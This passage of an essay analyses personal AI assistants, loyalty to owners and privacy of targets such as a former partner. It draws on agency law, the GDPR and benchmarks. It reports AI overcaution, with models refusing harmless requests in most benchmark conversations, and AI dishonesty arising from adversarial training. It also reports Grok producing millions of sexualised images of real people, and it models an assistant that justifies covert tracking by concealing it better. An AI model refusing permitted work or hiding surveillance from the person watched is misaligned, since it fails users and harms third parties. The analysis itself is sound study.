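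The risk of a leak can't explain what would be wrong with keeping a file that was certain never to leak. This limitation matters more to philosophers than to developers, because developers can't guarantee that a file will never leak.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that privacy depends on the norms of the setting that information comes from. These norms govern what is appropriate to reveal there and where the information may go next. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, adds that the right to privacy is a right to have information flow appropriately, rather than a right to control it or keep it from others. For example, a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's medical condition breaches the patient's privacy, even if the patient never finds out.

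Register and colleagues list five things to specify about any flow. Here they are for a photo that Mara sent Tom when they were together:

| | When she sent it | When Tom's assistant mines it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Mara's | Mara's |
| Sender | Mara | Tom's photo library |
| Receiver | Tom | the assistant, and perhaps its developer |
| Type of information | how she looked on holiday | whom she knows and where she goes |
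| Rule for passing it on | between partners | none that Mara would recognise |

Most of the rows have changed, even though the picture is the same. This explains how Mara could be happy to send the photo and still have a complaint about what happens to it later, without having been careless or changed her mind.

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* turns the theory into a procedure. We identify the setting, describe the flow, find the norms that apply and compare the flow with them. If the flow breaks a norm, we ask how that affects the purposes of the setting and other values. Breaking a norm can be justified. For example, if Mara went missing, the police would have a good reason to go through the same album.

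The norms can be hard to identify. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that information tends to flow freely between friends, which makes it hard to say when a friend has gone too far. People also disagree about what former partners may do with pictures. Some established norms are also bad. Levy and Schneier (2020), in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, describe a Saudi government website through which men could get a text message if a woman under their guardianship tried to board a plane. That flow of information may well have matched local expectations, so to object to it we have to go on to the second stage and ask how it affected the women, which brings back the arguments about autonomy and risk.

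Still, contextual integrity best explains what is wrong with mining the album. By that standard, Tom can keep a holiday photo and look at it now and then, as people ordinarily do, but his assistant shouldn't turn ten years of pictures into a record of Mara's friends and habits.

### When the watcher knows her

Mara's main protection against a stranger is that he knows little about her and can't pick up her phone. She doesn't have that protection against Tom. Levy and Schneier call privacy violations by partners, relatives, friends and carers "intimate threats", and argue that security designers have mostly ignored them. They cite a review of 40 smart home security studies that listed 29 kinds of attacker and almost never considered a domestic abuser.

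The problem is a common one. In one survey they cite, 31% of participants admitted to looking through someone else's phone without permission in the past year. In another, 85% of US domestic violence shelters had worked with survivors whose abusers had stalked them by GPS. (That is a share of shelters, so it doesn't tell us what share of survivors this happened to.)

Ordinary protections fail against people close to the target. Security questions rely on facts that partners know, such as the name of a first pet or a mother's maiden name. A login code sent to the target's phone gives little protection against someone who lives with her. The person who pays for a family phone plan can often see everyone's data. Someone close to the target may also have power over her because he knows about her immigration status or health, so she may not dare to lock him out even when she knows how.

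Motives are also mixed. Levy and Schneier imagine a husband who wants to know when his wife is on her way home so he can start dinner, but also wants to be sure she isn't going near a certain person's house. He would make the same request to an assistant whichever motive was stronger.

A personal AI probably makes all this worse. Much of what Tom knows about Mara is scattered across old emails, calendars and photos, and putting it together would take him weeks. That effort protected her a little, and an assistant that can read his accounts removes it.

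### Four conditions for consent

Many of these problems would go away if the target consented. Her consent counts only if she understands the use, can refuse without losing something she shouldn't have to lose, agrees to that specific use, and can later withdraw her agreement. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, similarly requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it.

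| | Informed | Free | Specific | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos given to a partner, mined after a breakup | no | yes | no | hardly |
| A partner pressed to share her location | yes | no | yes | at a price |
| A child whose parents track him | depends on age | rarely | sometimes | rarely |
| A person with dementia on a family camera | often not | doubtful | doubtful | rarely |

**Photos after a breakup.** Mara freely gave Tom her pictures to look at. In 2018 she could hardly have agreed to an assistant later working out her habits from them. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) similarly objects to websites' privacy notices, which assume that people can understand everything relevant when they agree.

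Andrew McClurg, a legal scholar Tunick discusses, thinks intimate partners implicitly promise not to expose each other to the world. On that view, Tom would break a promise by publishing Mara's pictures, but not obviously by mining them in private.

It's less clear whether Tom must delete all the holiday photos if Mara withdraws her consent, since he was there too and they are also a record of his life. A reasonable answer is that she can end any new use of the photos, such as searching, sorting or altering them, while Tom keeps the ordinary ones. She has a much stronger claim that he should delete intimate pictures, because she shared them out of a trust that has ended.

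Suppose a woman turns on location sharing because her partner says she would do it if she had nothing to hide. She knows what she is sharing and with whom. She can turn it off, but Levy and Schneier point out that doing so signals to him that she doesn't trust him, which can lead to worse abuse in an abusive relationship. In 2020 they criticised Apple's phones for announcing in the chat that a person had stopped sharing her location.

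Other couples share their locations happily, to plan dinner or to feel safe walking home. An assistant sees the same setting turned on whether or not the sharing is willing. The setting is therefore weak evidence of consent, and it gets weaker if the owner starts asking why their partner was at a particular address.

A six-year-old can't give informed consent to a tracking watch, and few people think his parents need his consent. They have a duty to keep him safe, and the law often gives them access to his records. Levy and Schneier note that US authorities have charged mothers with endangerment for leaving children in a car or a park while they ran errands, so some parents have reasons beyond anxiety to track their children.

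The case changes as the child grows up. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 48% of parents had looked through their teenager's phone records or messages, and 16% had tracked the teenager's location by phone. The test here has to be whether the monitoring serves the child's interests, including learning to manage without it, rather than consent alone. Levy and Schneier praise an app for parents of new drivers that showed only which city the teenager was in and stopped after 100 hours. A sixteen-year-old might still object, but his parents could at least explain what the tracking was for and when it would end.

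Families put cameras in nursing homes because they fear neglect or abuse, and the fear has some basis. Levy and Schneier cite an estimate that about 10% of elderly adults suffer abuse, neglect or financial exploitation. But when a resident with dementia can't consent, the decision usually passes to a representative, who is often the relative who wants the camera and is therefore approving their own request. Most of the US state laws that Levy and Schneier discuss treat the relative's decision as if it were the resident's own.

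An owner and the target can disagree about monitoring. In one study, adult children liked sensors, cameras and location tracking more than their elderly mothers did, but typically thought they could persuade their mothers to accept them.

Suppose the mother can no longer form a view and seems content. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whom a brain injury has left as contented as a well-fed infant, and argues that this is a misfortune for the man even though he doesn't mind it. By the same reasoning, the mother's calm in front of the camera doesn't settle whether being watched is good for her. What she used to say about privacy still matters, and so does any sign of distress now. It would also help to require agreement from someone other than the person watching, and to try a fall detector before putting a camera over the bed.

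### Faces in albums, on the web and in the street

Photographs show how quickly a use can outgrow the consent behind it.

Photo apps group pictures by face. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and groups faces with similar numbers, so Tom can label Mara once and find her in every picture, including those where she is blurred in the background. Register and colleagues distinguish "weak access", where a system acquires information about someone, from "strong access", where a mind perceives or understands it. The app's sorting may be only weak access, but it makes strong access very easy for Tom.

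This has happened to many people. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, it said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting such data. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law, and Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos. The Google settlement covered Illinois residents who appeared in a photo on the service, whether or not they had an account, so a person in Mara's position could file a claim. Developers can also limit face grouping itself.

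Web face search goes further, because it uses a picture of someone to look for the same face on other people's pages. PimEyes offers this to the public. Its terms allow users to search only for themselves, but that rule depends on users' honesty. Clearview AI, which sells a similar service to police, has claimed a database of more than 30 billion images, though outsiders can't easily tell how many people are in them. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell database access to most private companies and individuals in the United States. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million.

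If a target has moved away, this kind of search can reveal where she went. One picture on her new employer's website may be enough to connect her face to a town. She may have consented to that picture too, but only so that customers could see who worked there.

Smart glasses could let a wearer run a face search on people in the street. Google banned face recognition apps from its Glass headset in 2013. Soon afterwards, Tunick imagined a wearer who looks at a woman and immediately learns that she is a rape victim. The information is true, but she has lost the chance to decide how a stranger first comes to know her. In 2024 two Harvard students built a working version by connecting Meta's camera glasses to PimEyes and a language model, which could turn a stranger's face into a name and often an address. They tried it on dozens of people and didn't release the code. Their demonstration affected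 few people, but it showed that an owner could combine products already on sale to do what Google had banned from its own device.

### Fabricated images and Grok

A fabricated sexual image raises a different problem. If an AI invents a naked picture of Mara, Tom learns nothing true about her body, so it's not obvious that he has invaded her privacy.

Looking through people's clothes with X-ray goggles is plainly voyeurism. The philosopher Pruss doubts that it would be significantly different if the goggles only calculated what people probably look like underneath, from their visible features and the way their clothes hang. He also argues that deliberately imagining the same thing is wrong, but one can accept his view of the goggles without accepting that. A picture, unlike a thought, can be saved, copied and sent to Mara's employer. Even if Tom never shows it to anyone, he has used her likeness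 for a sexual purpose that she didn't agree to, which is an affront to her dignity whether or not the picture is accurate.

From late December 2025 into early 2026, users of the social network X flooded Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with requests to alter real photos of women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes requests to remove clothes, add bikinis and put the subjects in sexual positions. Grok created and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

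The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a broader estimate that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, so

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.6 \text{ million} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, about 23,000 of these were of children.

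These figures don't show how many people were targeted, because one woman might appear in a single image or in hundreds. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that the count included images of people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the researchers didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some people surely asked for pictures of themselves. Musk reposted generated images of himself in a bikini, and also one of Bill Gates. He could consent to the images of himself but not to the one of Gates, and someone looking only at the images couldn't tell whether their subjects had consented.

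X limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

In January, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X the same month and could fine it up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.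 Ofcom was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in mid-October (Ofcom, 2026).

The law differs between countries on whether an intimate image has to be shared to be illegal. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fabricated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover an image that Tom makes and keeps to himself, and it defines intimate images by nudity and sexual conduct, which excludes many of the bikini pictures. Since February 2026, UK law has made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. The UK law is closer to the view that a target can be wronged without finding out.

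### The household exemption

Data protection law may not help Mara with the rest. In Europe, the GDPR regulates almost anything a company does with her name, face or location, but it doesn't apply to a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The exemption is reasonable because without it, anyone with an address book would need a legal basis for it, and Mara could demand a copy of what Tom wrote about her in his diary.

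The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, published web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the court held that this wasn't a private activity, because anyone on the internet could read the pages. František Ryneš, a Czech man, put a camera on his house after repeated attacks, and it also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. In 2014 the court held that filming a public space isn't "purely" a household activity, although it accepted that protecting one's home and family could still justify it.

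Both judgments concerned an older directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption in almost the same words. They suggest that the law would cover Tom if he published Mara's pictures, and perhaps if he walked around filming passers-by with smart glasses. He is probably exempt if he sits at home while his assistant goes through photos he already owns. Laws against stalking and harassment still apply to him, but they usually require conduct well beyond looking. Levy and Schneier also note that judges and legislators have long been reluctant to intervene between family members.

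The exemption protects Tom but not the company behind his assistant, because the GDPR expressly applies to firms that provide the means for personal or household activities. Mara may still have trouble using the GDPR against the company. Most of her rights, including the right to have data erased, are against the "controller", which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. If the company sorts pictures of her only on Tom's instructions, it can argue that the controller is Tom, who is exempt. That argument is much weaker if the company also uses the pictures for its own purposes, such as training models or choosing advertisements.

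## What loyalty to an owner requires, and where it ends

If data protection law mostly doesn't restrict Tom from searching his own photos for Mara, perhaps his assistant should do as he asks. Many people who write about AI assistants worry less that an assistant will serve its owner too well than that it will quietly work for someone else, usually the company that built it.

### Why anyone would want a loyal assistant

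People tell doctors and lawyers things they keep from others, because they expect them to be on their side. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, want people to be able to expect the same of software. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the rest visible and puts the user's interests first. The more an owner trusts the assistant, the more he tells it, and the better it can help. If Tom expects a lecture or a report to the police, he may never mention that he can't stop thinking about Mara, and then the assistant can't suggest that he talk to someone.

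There is also the question of who would do the overruling. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the thinking behind the company's public description of how its models should behave. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions that it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". One of its examples is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it shouldn't start by asking the user to justify selling tobacco. (OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, with faithfulness to human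 intent as its foundation.)

This argument is serious because of the scale at which assistants operate. A secretary who refuses to type a letter inconveniences one employer, who can hire someone else, but a company that trains its assistant to refuse the same letter refuses it for millions of people who didn't elect the company. OpenAI also points out that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

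Targets need loyal assistants too. If Mara has one, she needs it to keep her new address from Tom, log each time he turns up, and help her write to a court about him. She may want to know where he works now so that she can avoid that street, a request that looks much like one of his. If assistants avoided anything involving an ex, Mara would lose help that she needs more than Tom does. An assistant that gave his feelings the same weight as hers might even encourage her to hear him out.

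### What human agents owe, and to whom

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, as an estate agent or an auctioneer does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a widely used summary of US law, describes this as a fiduciary relationship, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. An agent may not take a secret commission, work for the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. The agent must also follow all the principal's lawful instructions.

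In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, adds a distinction that matters for AI. Some fiduciaries are substitutes who decide what would be best for the person they serve. An ordinary agent is an extension of the principal and has to read instructions as the principal would now want them read. An estate agent who thinks a client is foolish to sell can say so, but the client decides whether to sell the house.

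Loyalty doesn't excuse an agent who wrongs somebody else. Business Law Today gives the example of a manager who carelessly causes a car accident while driving on company business. The manager is personally liable to the injured person, whether or not the company is also liable. According to Open Textbooks' *Tort Liability* (2016), an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong the victim can sue over) on the principal's orders is still liable for it, though he doesn't have to reimburse the principal. A principal who has an agent commit a wrong is liable too. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who hires an agent to fight a third person and then has to answer for the damage. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, sees it as part of the purpose of agency law that people may act through others but don't escape the consequences by doing so.

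So if Tom hired a man to break into Mara's flat, she could sue both of them. But an agent is liable only for breaching a duty that the agent personally owed to the injured person. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care. In another of Business Law Today's examples, a basketball player's agent forgets to tell the player about a contract. The agent owed that care to the player, so the other side can't recover damages from the agent. If Tom hires a researcher to sit in a library and compile a file of every mention of Mara in the local papers, it's hard to name a duty to Mara that this breaches. Under agency law, the researcher owes Tom loyalty and owes Mara nothing. Telling her about the file might even be disloyal, because it would use Tom's confidential information for her purposes.

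The researcher can quit, however. Under the Restatement, agents can end their authority by telling the principal that they renounce it. A researcher who found Tom's request creepy could leave that afternoon, though they might owe him something under their contract, and Tom would have to find someone else willing to do it. The duty to follow lawful instructions therefore binds only people who are willing to stay in the role. An AI assistant can't quit unless its developer gives it that option.

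### Three proposals for AI

Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies agency law to AI systems that shop for people. A user asks for a phonograph for under $500, and the assistant finds identical ones from two sellers. If it buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller, it has been disloyal, even though the user got a phonograph within budget. Riedl and Desai see a similar failure if the developer trained the AI to care about cruelty to animals and it chooses the more expensive seller because that seller opposes such cruelty. They conclude that AI agents should be loyal to the principal "except when the actions violate the law".

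This works well enough for phonographs, but it leaves out part of the human arrangement. Riedl and Desai note that human agents face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving, and that software doesn't. An AI that copied the researcher's duty to the principal would be as loyal as the researcher but wouldn't be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, and it's unsettled which company or person would be liable in its place.

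They also want AI agents to disclose whom they represent, so that third parties can decide whether to deal with that person. If the assistant wrote to Mara, this would help her by showing that a friendly enquiry came from Tom. Disclosure wouldn't help her if the assistant only looked her up. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call someone in her position a "non-user" in their review of 58 studies, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They trace part of the problem to the usual chat design, which has a single slot for human input, labelled "user", and to training that rewards good answers to whoever fills it.

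Aguirre and colleagues do consider people other than the owner. Their assistant would mostly stay within the law, though an owner rushing to hospital could take responsibility for driving five miles an hour over the limit. They also respond to an objection from Stuart Russell, who imagines a man who has accidentally arranged dinner with both his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and a visiting secretary-general. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that true loyalty includes the owner's manners and values, and a considerate man wouldn't want a planeload of people delayed. More advanced assistants could let owners choose how much weight to give other people's interests, above a required minimum.

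How high would the minimum have to be to protect Mara? In the earlier example, a hurtful message raised Tom's wellbeing by 3 and lowered hers by 4. If the assistant gives her loss a weight of $m$, it sends the message whenever

$$3 > 4m, \quad \text{that is, whenever } m < 0.75$$

Even a minimum weight of 0.5 doesn't stop the message, and if Tom gained 5 instead of 3, full weight wouldn't stop it either. Aguirre and colleagues also want "hard ethical limits" for very sophisticated assistants, but they don't list any. They concede that learning from the owner's values doesn't help when owners don't care about other people, and they expect bad actors to use AI for their own ends.

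Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, models a personal AI on doctors and lawyers rather than ordinary agents. A fiduciary assistant would act in its user's best interests, disclose conflicts and keep confidences. For instance, Grok might remind a user who asked about Elon Musk who owns it. Because a fiduciary assistant serves the user's interests and not just their instructions, it could refuse advice on self-harm and would stop trying to prolong conversations that were bad for the user. It would still give information about vaping, but it could refuse acts that are illegal or "highly unethical". Erickson lists whether harm falls on the user or on other people as one consideration for drawing this line, but leaves open how much it should count.

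| | Serves the owner's | Stops at | What third parties get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law (for humans) | instructions | unlawful instructions | a claim against an agent who breaches a duty to them |
| Riedl and Desai | goals as a buyer | illegal acts | the name of the principal |
| Aguirre and colleagues | interests and values | illegal acts, with small exceptions | a minimum weight |
| Erickson | best interests | illegal or highly unethical acts | an open question |

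In DeMott's terms, Erickson's assistant is closer to a substitute than to an extension. But its duty is to look after Tom, so it has a reason to put the album away only if the album is bad for him.

### PrincipalBench

In June 2026, Li and Shi published PrincipalBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI models manage loyalty in practice. A principal briefs an agent in private, and a counterparty tries to get information or concessions out of the agent in a separate channel. Companies already sell agents that do this kind of work. Pine AI, where Li works, has one that negotiates bills by phone.

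In one test item, a woman is selling a 2019 Honda Civic. She asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 at the very least, and doesn't want the buyer to know that or to know that she is keen to sell. Li and Shi distinguish six ways in which the agent can fail someone like her:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | It tells the buyer that her minimum is $12,000. |
| Capitulation | It accepts $11,500 because the buyer threatens to walk away. |
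| Posture | It mentions that she seems motivated. |
| Authoring | It drafts a listing that reads "willing to take $12k". |
| Moderation | In a workplace investigation, it reveals who the witness was. |
| Over-refusal (which they call "sanity") | It won't summarise the seller's own notes for her. |

The benchmark has 75 items. Li and Shi ran 13 models on a core of 36 items, each with three different sets of background instructions, for a total of 108 conversations per model. They repeated this five times. Language models played the counterparties and judged the results. A conversation counted as harmful if the agent failed the principal in any of these ways, fabricated something, or deceived someone.

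Nine of the models did harm in at most 19.5% of conversations. GLM-4.6 did harm in 46%, and the other three were far worse: 53.6% for GPT-5-mini, 71.1% for GPT-5 and 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. These three weren't indiscreet. They leaked in only 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine better models. But they refused legitimate requests in 67%, compared with 14%. Some of these requests were as harmless as they come. In one item, the agent only has to give a coworker a sourdough recipe, and it fails if it sends the coworker to a website instead. (Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and several of the others, so the pattern is more useful than the ranking.)

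Li and Shi also wrote loyalty instructions that describe the counterparty as "an adversarial stranger" whose credentials and urgency are merely tactics. In a single run, these cut harm from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-32B but raised it from 44% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, which was already refusing too much. The instructions also made agents suspicious of their own principals, whose requests they refused in 9 of 12 conversations designed to check for this. Labelling each message to show who the agent was talking to reduced that to 3.

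Training ran into a similar problem. Li and Shi trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one that had the loyalty instructions. After one round, it leaked in 13 of 108 conversations and over-refused in 32. After a second, it leaked in 9 and over-refused in 35. More rounds, reinforcement learning and four times as much data all failed to produce a model that rarely did either. Li and Shi call this a structural limit, which is a strong conclusion to draw from training experiments on two small models, though they also cite a comparable trade-off in a much larger one. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam. This result is more worrying for a target, because it suggests that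 hardening an AI against the other party can also make it less honest.

PrincipalBench doesn't test whether the principal should get what he wants. A hypothetical added item could make Tom the principal, with a briefing that tells the agent to persuade Mara to meet him and not to reveal that he has moved to her street. Mara replies, "Please stop writing to me." Stopping would be capitulation, because the agent would be giving up its principal's position under pressure, and telling her where Tom lives now would be a leak. Under the loyalty instructions, repetition is no reason to concede, so her second and third requests to stop would count for no more than her first.

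If the roles were swapped, so that Mara was the principal and Tom was pressing for her address, she would need the same stubbornness from the agent. A score that measures only loyalty can't distinguish these two cases. Even in the workplace item, the agent protects the witness only because the principal asked it to.

### A lawful file on Mara

Suppose Tom asks his assistant to keep a file of everything public about Mara and update it each evening. The assistant finds her race results, her employer's staff page, and photos that friends have posted from a class she takes on Thursdays. Tom reads the file at home and never contacts her. In many places this may well be legal. If the law were the only limit on the assistant's loyalty, it would have to do this job as well as it could.

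The rule has advantages. Legislatures make laws in public and voters can replace the legislators, whereas nobody voted for an AI company's standards of decency. Owners can also find out in advance what their assistants won't do. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for "Law-Following AIs", which would refuse to break the law even if their principals ordered them to. Even these would be a large improvement on an assistant that learns only from how long Tom looks.

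But the law took shape when compiling such a file took weeks, so legislators had little reason to forbid something that so few people would bother to do. Aguirre and colleagues expect new legal and social norms to develop, often after newsworthy transgressions. Those norms would come too late to protect the people already wronged.

The rule also makes Mara's protection depend on geography, as it does with fabricated nude pictures in Britain and the United States. The law itself is also sometimes wrong. Where a woman needs a male guardian's permission to travel, an assistant that is loyal within the law would help the guardian keep her at home and refuse to help her leave.

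A developer that sets limits stricter than the law seems to be making moral judgements again. OpenAI's argument, though, is about training models on a company's view of what is good for society. It suits the tobacco business, where the harm falls mostly on customers who choose to smoke and people disagree about how far to let them. Mara made no such choice, and the assistant would be targeting her in particular. A developer that lets its assistant compile the file has also made a decision about her and everyone in her position. OpenAI has rules that users can't override, including some against direct physical harm. So developers can't avoid moral judgement altogether, but they can limit it to a few matters and publish what they decide, which partly answers the worry about power.

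*Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which compares the AI to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Safety codes are usually law, so the comparison alone goes no further than Riedl and Desai. But the constitution also calls for care with legal acts that moderately harm third parties, which would cover Tom's file. It generally treats harm to many people as worse than local harm, though, which is less helpful to Mara because she is only one person.

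Refusing to build the file wouldn't betray Tom in the sense that matters most to fiduciary law. The core of the duty of loyalty is a ban on self-dealing, and neither the assistant nor its developer profits at Tom's expense by leaving Mara alone. The assistant does disobey Tom, but the Restatement treats obedience as a separate duty of performance.

Agreements can also limit what an agent takes on. DeMott describes a collector who sold his coins through Sotheby's and said he had told the auction house to keep away from an expert he detested. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway, and the court found no breach of duty because the contract gave the auction house complete discretion over which experts to consult. A developer could announce at the outset that its assistant doesn't compile files on people who haven't agreed to it. Tom would then know what the assistant wouldn't do, and he could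 still rely on it for help with his taxes, his health and his bad nights. But it would be disloyal for the assistant to accept the job and secretly leave out the Thursday class.

How well a limit like this works depends on its wording. Mara might ask for a file on Tom so that she knows which streets to avoid, and he wouldn't have agreed to that either.

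## Five rules for weighing owner and target

A developer that wants its assistant to leave Mara alone, but still help her when she is the owner, has to state exactly what the assistant will refuse. Most proposals use one of five rules or a mixture of them. Let $t$ and $m$ be the changes an action makes to Tom's and Mara's welfare, compared with the assistant doing nothing, with losses counted as negative.

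1. Owner only, within the law. The AI takes the lawful action with the highest $t$ and ignores $m$.
2. Weighted sum. The AI takes the action with the highest $t + \lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the target. Doing nothing scores 0, and equal weight means $\lambda = 1$.
3. Side constraints. The developer lists acts that the AI never does to a target. The AI serves its owner as well as it can without them, and no value of $t$ takes an act off the list.
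4. Consent gate. The AI sees, tracks, depicts or reaches a specific person for its owner only if that person has given informed, free and revocable permission for that use.
5. Asymmetric rule. The AI may decline to help its owner but may not act against him. It may refuse to locate Mara, but it may not warn her, deceive Tom or delete his files for her sake.

Suppose the evening report on where Mara has been is lawful where Tom lives and is worth 10 to him. (All the numbers here are invented.) If Mara never finds out, she loses 8, because she is deciding where to live and whom to see without knowing that he is watching. If she finds out, she is also frightened and loses 40. In a second version, Tom is obsessed, and the same report is worth 50 to him. Suppose also that one of the side constraints is never to tell one person where another is or has been.

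| Rule | Secret report | Open report | If the report is worth 50 to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only, within the law | sends | sends | sends both |
| Equal-weight sum | sends (+2) | refuses (−30) | sends both (+42 and +10) |
| Side constraint | refuses | refuses | refuses both |
| Consent gate | refuses | refuses | refuses both |
| Asymmetric rule | may refuse | may refuse | may refuse both |

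Under the owner-only rule, the assistant would send the report whether Mara lost 8 or 8,000. It would also have a mild reason to keep the report secret from her, because she might change her habits if she knew about it, making it worth less to Tom. Better law is the only fix within this rule, because a developer that adds its own prohibitions has adopted side constraints.

### A sum that rewards hiding

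The equal-weight sum at least includes Mara, but it lets Tom follow her only as long as she doesn't know. If $p$ is the chance that she finds out, the expected total is

$$10 - 8(1-p) - 40p = 2 - 32p$$

which is positive when $p$ is below 1/16, or about 6%. Suppose the assistant's first plan has a 10% chance of discovery. The total is −1.2, so it refuses. Then it finds a way to cut the chance to 1%, perhaps by reminding Tom never to mention a place that Mara hasn't told him about. Now the total is about +1.7 and the report goes ahead. The assistant has made the project permissible by getting better at hiding it.

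We could give Mara more weight. The secret report fails once her weight $\lambda$ is above 1.25, but if Tom gains 50, it fails only above 6.25. A weight that high would also block reasonable requests. Suppose Tom wants to remind his flatmate about the rent, which is worth 3 to him and causes the flatmate 0.5 of irritation. At a weight of 6.25, the irritation counts for just over 3.1, so the assistant won't send the reminder.

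A better fix is to count what Mara would lose if she knew, which is 40, whether or not she finds out. The secret report then scores −30, the same as the open one, so hiding it doesn't improve the score. This rule still allows a surprise party, because the guest of honour wouldn't much mind learning about the plans.

But it doesn't deal with obsession. If obsession raises Tom's gain to 50, the total is +10 even after the assistant subtracts the full 40. The assistant therefore refuses Tom when he is merely curious but gives him his report once he is obsessed, which seems backwards. Excluding malicious preferences doesn't help, because Tom means Mara no harm.

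Giving the assistant more options helps a little. If an evening with a friend is worth 6 to Tom and does Mara no harm, it outscores the secret report by 6 to 2. But if Tom is obsessed, the report scores 42 and is still chosen over the evening.

The remaining fix is to cap how much a wish to see or follow someone can count. If the cap is 20, say, and Mara's loss is always 40, Tom's obsession can't outweigh it. But the cap mustn't apply to safety. A woman who needs to know whether a man who has threatened to kill her is nearby has far more than 20 at stake, and an assistant that capped her interest at 20 would refuse her. So the developer has to distinguish a wish to see or follow someone from a need to be safe from them. And since Tom's wish can't outweigh Mara's loss however strong it is, the cap acts as a side constraint.

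The numbers are also uncertain. Tom's assistant spends hours a day with him and may estimate his 10 quite well, but Mara's 8 is a guess. If her true figure is 11, the equal-weight sum should have come out against the secret report. An error like that hardly matters for the rent reminder, so the sum is a reasonable way to decide that case.

### One assistant for everyone

Perhaps the mistake is letting Tom's assistant weigh his interests against Mara's. An assistant that served both of them would hear from Mara directly.

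*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared similar arrangements across 77 scenarios and five AI models. Each group of users had either one shared agent, called a coordinator, or a separate agent for each user. The users competed for something they shared, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In the food orders and travel bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as separate agents that could message each other did.

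Much of the trouble was that agents finalised orders or bookings before reading the request. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that finalised it. But it was in the text that agent was working from in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. When it was in that text, the outcome honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that stopped agents from finalising anything until they had read their messages. With the check, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it.

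Mara differs from these users because she has no agent and isn't trying to share anything with Tom. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the requests to leave room for compromise, but there is very little room for it when Tom either knows where Mara is or doesn't. A coordinator that maximised Tom and Mara's combined welfare would still choose the secret report, which gives a total of +2.

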